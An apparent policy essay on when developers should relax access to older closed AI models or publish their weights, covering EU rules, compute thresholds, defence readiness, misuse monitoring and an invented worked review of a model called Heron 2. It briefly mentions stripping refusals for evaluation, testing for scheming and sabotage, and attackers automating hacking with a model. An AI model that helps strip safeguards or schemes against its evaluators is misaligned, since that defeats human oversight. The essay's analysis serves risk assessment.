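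The Act spares providers of free and open-source models some of the usual documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. Leaving the systemic-risk category would therefore reduce the documentation required to release a model as free and open source, but the category doesn't determine whether weights may or must be published.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, also lightens some duties. A developer that has signed the Code can skip the outside evaluation otherwise required for a particular risk if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a "safe reference model". The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and the developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The new model qualifies if the developer can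 foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm and it scores at most negligibly higher on the relevant benchmarks.

The method of comparing risks one at a time is worth copying. But it would not make sense for a developer to use the hosted version of an old model as the reference when deciding whether to publish that model's weights. Although the model's abilities would be the same, users could remove the safeguards, so the ways of causing harm would be different.

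The Code also contains an exemption similar to the abandoned American one. Developers do not have to follow the Code's security commitments for a model with capabilities inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This compares capabilities directly, which avoids the main fault of the American rule, but it leaves unclear whether a closed model counts as "inferior" if it is worse at programming and better at biology. It is safest for the developer of such a model to assume that it must be inferior in every dangerous field to qualify.

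### Fixed limits and moving ones

Regulators like computing limits because a developer knows how many operations it used to train a model. A limit can stay fixed or move with either the frontier or the best open-weight model, and the choice matters a great deal to the owner of an old model.

The table applies three limits to a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations: a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations, a limit set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, and the limit from the 2025 export rule.

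| Situation | Fixed limit | A tenth of the largest run | Export rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run 5 × 10²⁶; N is 8 × 10²⁵ | Restricted | Restricted (limit 5 × 10²⁵) | Restricted (limit 10²⁶) |
| Largest run 5 × 10²⁷; N still 8 × 10²⁵ | Restricted | Free (limit 5 × 10²⁶) | Restricted (limit 10²⁶) |
| Largest run 5 × 10²⁷; N is 3 × 10²⁶ | Restricted | Free (limit 5 × 10²⁶) | Free (limit 3 × 10²⁶) |

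The two moving limits give different results in the middle row, where closed developers have trained much larger models but open developers have made no progress. A limit that follows the frontier lifts the restriction on the old model even though misusers have no substitute for it. The export rule, which follows open-weight models, keeps the old model restricted until they have one. If marginal risk is the reason for loosening access, the limit should follow open-weight models.

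A fixed limit on computing keeps an old model restricted indefinitely, and each year it fails to cover more new models that are just as capable. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 could then be matched in 2027 with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, well under the limit. A capability threshold, which is a fixed limit on measured ability, avoids this problem, but ability is much harder to measure than computing.

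Neither moving limit depends on how dangerous a model is, so both would allow the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon once the rest of the industry had advanced far enough. A moving limit is therefore useful for choosing which old models to review, but a danger ceiling is still needed to decide which to release.

### Defences are ready

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that once a leading company reaches some ability, the cost of reaching it falls until many others can afford it. Trying to prevent this indefinitely would take more and more intrusive controls. She called the period before a dangerous ability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer", and wanted society to use it to build defences.

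For an old model, this suggests loosening access when the defences against its most dangerous abilities are in place. The developer would have to define "in place". Suppose a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and the developer gives it to defenders, who need 60 days to find the flaws and write patches. Every 30 days after that, half of the machines that are still vulnerable get patched.

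| Days after the repairs are ready | Machines still vulnerable | Total days since defenders got the model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 90 |
| 60 | 25% | 120 |
| 100 | about 10% | 160 |
| 150 | about 3% | 210 |

If the developer waits until 90 per cent of machines have the repairs, it waits about 160 days, or a little over five months. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so an open model might find the same flaws before defenders had finished installing the repairs, even if the developer kept its own model restricted. Attackers can also use the repairs to locate the flaws, as Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox demonstrated, so the most dangerous time may come just after the repairs are published.

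In biology, the defences could take years. A developer that waited for them would withhold its model long after an equivalent was available, unless other developers waited too. Waiting for defences is workable only when defenders can finish before equivalent models arrive, or when those models are also restricted.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, describes how developers began giving their strongest cybersecurity models to defenders first during 2026. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. The company announced wider access on 2 June, and a week later launched Claude Fable 5, a "Mythos-class" model for general use.

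OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI kept the full abilities for a small vetted group.

The table compares what happened to these models with two open-weight releases and OpenAI's earlier security model.

| Restricted model | Who had it first | What the public got later |
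|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected defenders | A different model, Claude Fable 5, built for general use |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview | Approved security users | Nothing; it closes in February 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra with full cyber abilities | A small vetted group | Astra with refusals for advanced cyber requests |
| GLM-5.3 | Vetted security partners | The same model, through an API and then as open weights |
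| Mistral Large 4 with fewer restrictions | Security companies, vetted partners and state authorities | The weights of a further-trained version |

The American companies gave the public a safeguarded alternative instead of opening the restricted versions once defenders had used them. These cases are therefore poor evidence that a period of restricted use makes the original model safe to release, but they show that a company can meet most public demand without lifting the restriction. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has since opened Mythos Preview to everyone.

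GLM-5.3 is the closest example of a developer restricting a model and later opening it. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI cited the model's potential for misuse and let security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. The company then widened access and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and other preparations. Tse and colleagues, whose framework has contributors who work for Z.AI, do not name a result that would have stopped the release. Two months later, the published model could still turn new Firefox patches into attacks, so early access may have helped the partners but did not remove the danger for everyone else.

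RUSI also criticises companies for setting their own access tiers without shared standards. Some security researchers did not understand what kind of access they had received. Governments have added conditions too. A US executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary preview of new models for the government, based on a classified threshold. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has met it or hold anyone to it.

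Export controls, prompted partly by a disputed flaw in the safeguards, led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later that month, so defenders lost access too. A plan that relies on defenders having early access needs to cover what happens if they lose it.

Early access mostly benefits the organisations that receive it. RUSI warns that restricted releases leave out other countries and can distract from basic protections, such as secure logins, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers. A small hospital may still have none of these after the largest software companies have fixed their products. A readiness condition should therefore be based on the defences of the people a wider release would put at risk, not those of the partners who tested the model.

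### Waiting for signs of misuse

Developers can also watch what people do with a model and loosen access if they see no serious misuse, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-2.

Seeing no misuse proves little unless the developer would probably have noticed it. Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance of detecting each serious incident, independently of the others. If ten incidents happen, it has about an 11 per cent chance of missing them all (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). That chance falls below 5 per cent only if there are at least 14 incidents. With a detection rate of 80 per cent, two would be enough.

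Misuse is much easier to detect when a model runs on its developer's own servers. Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model, with custom software around it, to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets. Anthropic could investigate because the attackers were using its hosted service.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers can look for misuse of open-weight models indirectly, by studying abuse of comparable hosted models, monitoring the altered versions that people share publicly, and exchanging warnings. These methods can reveal kinds of misuse, but not how often it happens, and they miss anyone who works privately.

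Evidence that criminals are using a comparable open-weight model confirms that they have a substitute, which lowers the marginal risk of opening the old model. But it also confirms that models of this ability cause real harm, which counts against release if the developer has set a fixed ceiling on risk. The developer should decide in advance how it would treat such evidence, or it will be tempted to pick whichever interpretation supports release.

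Observed misuse works best as a reason to end access. A developer that restores an old model to its API can keep a promise to withdraw it after a confirmed serious attack, but it could not keep that promise if it had released the weights for download.

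## A full review of one hypothetical model

A developer reviewing an old model may find that open-weight rivals match it in one field but not in another, and the developer must still decide about each access level. The following case shows one way to do this. Larkspur, its Heron models, their open-weight rivals and all numbers about them are invented.

Larkspur launched a closed model, Heron 2, on 1 May 2025. It had trained the model heavily on laboratory work for drug companies and could not rule out that Heron 2 would help someone make a biological weapon, so it offered the model only to approved companies. Heron 3 followed in December 2025 and Heron 4 in July 2026, both available to the public with better filters. On 1 November 2026, Heron 2 is 18 months old and has two successors, but it is harder to access than either.

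### What recent proposals offer

Four recent proposals each supply part of a review like this, but none sets a rule for older models.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as they have shown to be safe. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but is useful to science, they suggest letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. They want public AI safety institutes to write the thresholds and test methods, so that one company cannot publish what another considers too dangerous.

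Özcan and colleagues' main example of such a mismatch is from 2025. Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because of weapons risks, while DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, beat it on a general index. They conclude that the industry needs common standards. Someone who judges by marginal risk might instead conclude that Anthropic could relax its restrictions, though a general index isn't enough evidence for that.

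The Centre for Future Generations' later article, *Can open weight models ever be safe*, recommends judging whether developers can release a model safely "under current conditions". That wording allows a different answer about the same model later.

The closest thing to a rule for older models comes from Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, which published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says that a model held back today can become less risky as defences change, and that new evidence might then justify opening it. But it acknowledges that it has not decided what evidence should justify each step, or what should stop one.

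| Proposal | What to compare the model with | When to reassess | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Common thresholds for specific threats | As technical safeguards improve | National teams that collect and analyse reports of misuse |
| Tse and colleagues | Existing tools and closed models | After a material change, including a new mode of release, and periodically | Altered versions on public sites, and abuse of similar hosted models |
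| Zhang | The needs of a described attacker | When a developer revises its description of attackers or releases a frontier model | No method for published weights, but a public registry of tests |
| Thinking Machines | Existing open-weight models | Before each step to wider access | Supervised public use before the weights come out |

Two of these would work badly for Heron 2. Only an action by the developer triggers Zhang's reassessments, so a model would never get one just by getting older. Heron 2 is well below the closed frontier in general, so Tse and colleagues' sliding scale would give it only a simplified evaluation, which could miss its unusual strength in biology. Their red lines would help only if somebody ran the biology tests.

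### Setting the conditions

Larkspur hires an outside evaluator, which fixes the conditions on 1 September 2026, before it tests anything. Larkspur may publish the weights only if:

- Heron 2 is at most 5 percentage points better than the best comparable open-weight model in general ability, cybersecurity and biology, after allowing for chance
- it scores below 65 per cent in biology, whatever other models score (the evaluator considers 80 per cent dangerous and leaves 15 points for better tools)
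- a search of the model recovers no private records from its training data.

The evaluator also describes the attackers it has in mind, using two examples from Zhang. The biology example is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone for one to six months, with less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. Such a person already knows the textbook material, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning as well as whether it can answer questions.

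Zhang's example is inconsistent about this researcher's technical skill. The rating describes someone who can run a model independently, but the accompanying text describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chat services. Downloadable weights would be little use to someone that inexperienced without help. The evaluator assumes the higher skill level.

Heron 2 has 200 billion weights. At one byte each, they need three 80-gigabyte processors, which cost about $75,000 at the price used earlier. The researcher can't afford that, but Zhang includes computing among university resources, so the evaluator assumes the researcher could run Heron 2. The best open-weight rival, Tern, has 230 billion weights and also needs three processors.

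For cybersecurity, the evaluator uses the attackers Zhang describes, a group of five criminals who have between $50,000 and $1 million and want results within a week. Zhang warns that low-budget tests can underestimate well-funded attackers, so the evaluator allows each model $100 of computing per task, or $80,000 over 800 tasks, which such a group could afford.

### The results

The evaluator retrains both models to stop refusing, gives them the same current tools and sets them 800 tasks in each field.

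| Field | Heron 2 (invented) | Tern (invented) | Heron 2's lead, with 95 per cent range | At most 5 points ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 61% | 70% | −9 points (−13.6 to −4.4) | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | 44% | 47% | −3 points (−7.9 to 1.9) | Yes |
| Biology | 58% | 49% | 9 points (4.1 to 13.9) | No |

The whole range has to fall below 5 points to pass. In cybersecurity, Heron 2 might really be slightly better than Tern, but probably by no more than 1.9 points. In biology, it could be almost 14 points better.

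The result depends heavily on the number of tasks. The Virology Capabilities Test, a real test that Zhang describes, has 322 questions. If two models both scored 58 per cent on a test of that size, the range would extend to about 7.6 points, so even an exact tie would fail the 5-point condition. With 800 tasks, the range would extend to 4.8 points and a tie would pass.

Heron 2's biology score is below the fixed limit of 65 per cent, and a search for 5,000 private records recovers none. Heron 2 therefore fails only one condition for publishing its weights, the comparison with Tern.

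Hosted access needs different tests because Larkspur can keep its filters on and close accounts. The evaluator checks how Heron 2 treats vulnerable users, whether the biology filter built for Heron 4 also works on Heron 2, and whether outsiders could copy the weights from Larkspur's servers.

| Access level considered | Test | Result (invented) | Decision | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Harmful replies in 1,000 long conversations; at most 3 points more than Heron 4 | 3% against 2%; at most 2.4 points more after allowing for chance | Open to everyone | 1 May 2027 |
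| API | The filter stops at least 95% of 500 dangerous biology requests | 98% | Open to everyone, with the filter on | 1 May 2027, or at once after serious misuse |
| Fine-tuning and study of the model's inner workings on Larkspur's servers | A security team tries for two weeks to copy the weights | It fails | Open to 40 vetted research groups | 1 February 2027 |
| Weights for selected researchers | The same conditions as open weights, because a recipient could leak them | Misses the biology condition | No | 1 February 2027 |
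| Open weights | All three conditions | Passes in general ability and cybersecurity, misses in biology | No | 1 February 2027, or within 30 days of a stronger open-weight model |

Larkspur restricts fine-tuning to vetted groups because, as Thinking Machines points out, fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than ordinary API access does. This loses some of the research benefit, because 60 groups applied for the 40 places and those that got in depend on Larkspur's servers.

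The review date for the weights is based on a forecast. The best open-weight score in biology has been rising by about 3 points a month, so an open model should reach Heron 2's 58 per cent in about three months. If none has by 1 February, the weights stay closed.

### Changing one input

Suppose another open-weight model, Dunlin, had come out in August 2026. It also runs on three processors and scores 60 per cent in biology. Everything else stays the same.

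Heron 2 would then be 2 points behind the best open-weight model in biology, with a range from 6.8 points behind to 2.8 ahead. That is within the limit, so Heron 2 would meet every condition without having changed, and Larkspur could publish the weights on 1 November.

Publication would still be optional. Larkspur would have to decide whether the gain to researchers who want to study Heron 2 itself, including the 20 groups that missed out on places, justified the remaining risk.

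Dunlin would make no difference if the evaluator had set the fixed limit at 55 per cent, because Heron 2 scores 58.

### Who should decide

The 5-point margin affects the decision as much as any test result, so a developer that chooses it after seeing the scores can choose the outcome. To publish Heron 2, the developer could set the margin at 15 points, and the original results would pass because the range ends at 13.9. If it wanted to withhold the model, it could require that Heron 2 have no possible lead at all, and then even Dunlin would not be good enough.

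Developers have commercial reasons both to release a model and to withhold it. Özcan and colleagues note that a company may give a model away to encourage others to build on it or to raise demand for its other products. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that customers could fine-tune Inkling on Tinker, the company's customisation service, as soon as the weights came out. Larkspur also has a reason to withhold Heron 2, since contracts with drug companies bring in $30 million a year (also invented) and some customers would leave if they could run the model themselves. A developer that decides alone may therefore release a dangerous model to win customers, or cite the risk of biological weapons to protect its sales.

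An outside evaluator has less to gain from either result. Thinking Machines used four for Inkling: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company reported that the evaluators found no meaningful added risk compared with existing open-weight models, but it summarised their findings itself and made the final decision.

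Evaluators can also disagree because they look at different things. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both concluded that AI could not yet create such weapons without expert help. The National Academies focused on specialised design tools and was fairly reassuring, while RAND studied general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance. A developer that could choose between two such evaluators would have a good idea in advance of the answer it would get. An evaluator may also be too cautious, since people will blame it for a disaster after an approval but will rarely notice the benefits lost after a refusal.

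Governments know things the other two don't, such as which groups are trying to get a pathogen. Özcan and colleagues suggest that safety institutes work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies to turn secret findings into guidance that others can use. But a government might decide for reasons other than safety. Özcan and colleagues also expected that the US might keep its most advanced models closed as national security assets, and noted doubts about whether China would keep letting its companies publish theirs. A government could hold back a harmless old model to keep it from a rival country, or press for the release of a dangerous one to help its own industry.

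In a reasonable division of roles, the developer proposes a change, an evaluator chosen by someone else sets the conditions and runs the tests, and a government body has a limited time to object on the grounds of a few listed dangers. Larkspur's review falls short of this because Larkspur chose and paid the evaluator. The developer should remain free to withhold the weights of a model that passes, since the tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

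### What to publish

Outsiders can check a decision like this only if the developer publishes enough about it. Inkling's published record is thin: Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found its model card, the document that describes a model and its tests, much shorter than those he expected from American AI companies. For Heron 2, the record should include:

- the exact version tested, with its tools, settings and computing budget
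- the attackers considered, the conditions and the date on which the evaluator fixed them
- the open-weight models used for comparison, and why the evaluator chose them
- all results with their ranges, including the failed biology comparison
- who ran the tests, who paid, and what the developer removed before publication
- the decision on each access level, any disagreement about it, and the next review date.

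Some details of the biology tasks should stay private because they could help an attacker. A government body or a second evaluator can check those details.

Zhang bases the complaint about vague descriptions of attackers on the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, which builds programming models, describes a computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on an attack. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe an attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. The other policies often use the term "well-resourced", which could mean almost anything.

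Zhang proposes that an independent body audit whether developers followed their stated plans and record the plans and results in a public registry. For older models, the registry should also list every review that is due, so that anyone could see if Larkspur's February review had been skipped.

### What can still be done after publication

Suppose Dunlin exists and Larkspur publishes Heron 2's weights. Larkspur can still look for altered versions, warn people who may be at risk and reconsider its next release.

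Tracking works best if Larkspur prepares for it by putting a hidden mark in the weights before publication. The mark may later identify a copy even after someone has modified it. Researchers can also sometimes work out which model an altered version came from. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can defeat both methods with some effort, but think the methods make anonymous misuse harder.

The number of copies is a bigger problem. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that such sites struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Automatic scanners have found security flaws in thousands of models, but they look for flaws such as hidden back doors, and a model without them could still be good at making pathogens.

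If users post 2,000 altered versions of Heron 2 in three months and a biology test costs $500 (both figures are invented), testing every version would cost $1 million. Testing the 100 most downloaded would cost $50,000, but could miss a dangerous version that only a few people want. Larkspur should therefore also test versions whose descriptions advertise removed refusals or extra training in biology.

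Larkspur can warn defenders without finding every copy. If it learns that a fine-tuned Heron 2 gives better help with a certain pathogen than its tests predicted, it can tell biosecurity agencies, which can tighten controls on the materials and equipment involved. It should share the details privately at first, because a full public account would also show attackers what to try. Özcan and colleagues want national teams to collect such reports and exchange them across borders, since people can download the weights anywhere.

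Serious misuse of Heron 2 would also be a good reason for Larkspur to postpone publishing Heron 3's weights, planned for May 2027, and repeat the tests. The delay would help if Heron 3 is better at the same dangerous task, but would achieve little if Heron 3 is worse at it because Larkspur filtered the relevant material out of its training data. Either way, Larkspur and its evaluator should check whether the misuse came from an ability they had scored as safe. If it did, the 65 per cent limit was too high, and they should lower it before they review any other model.
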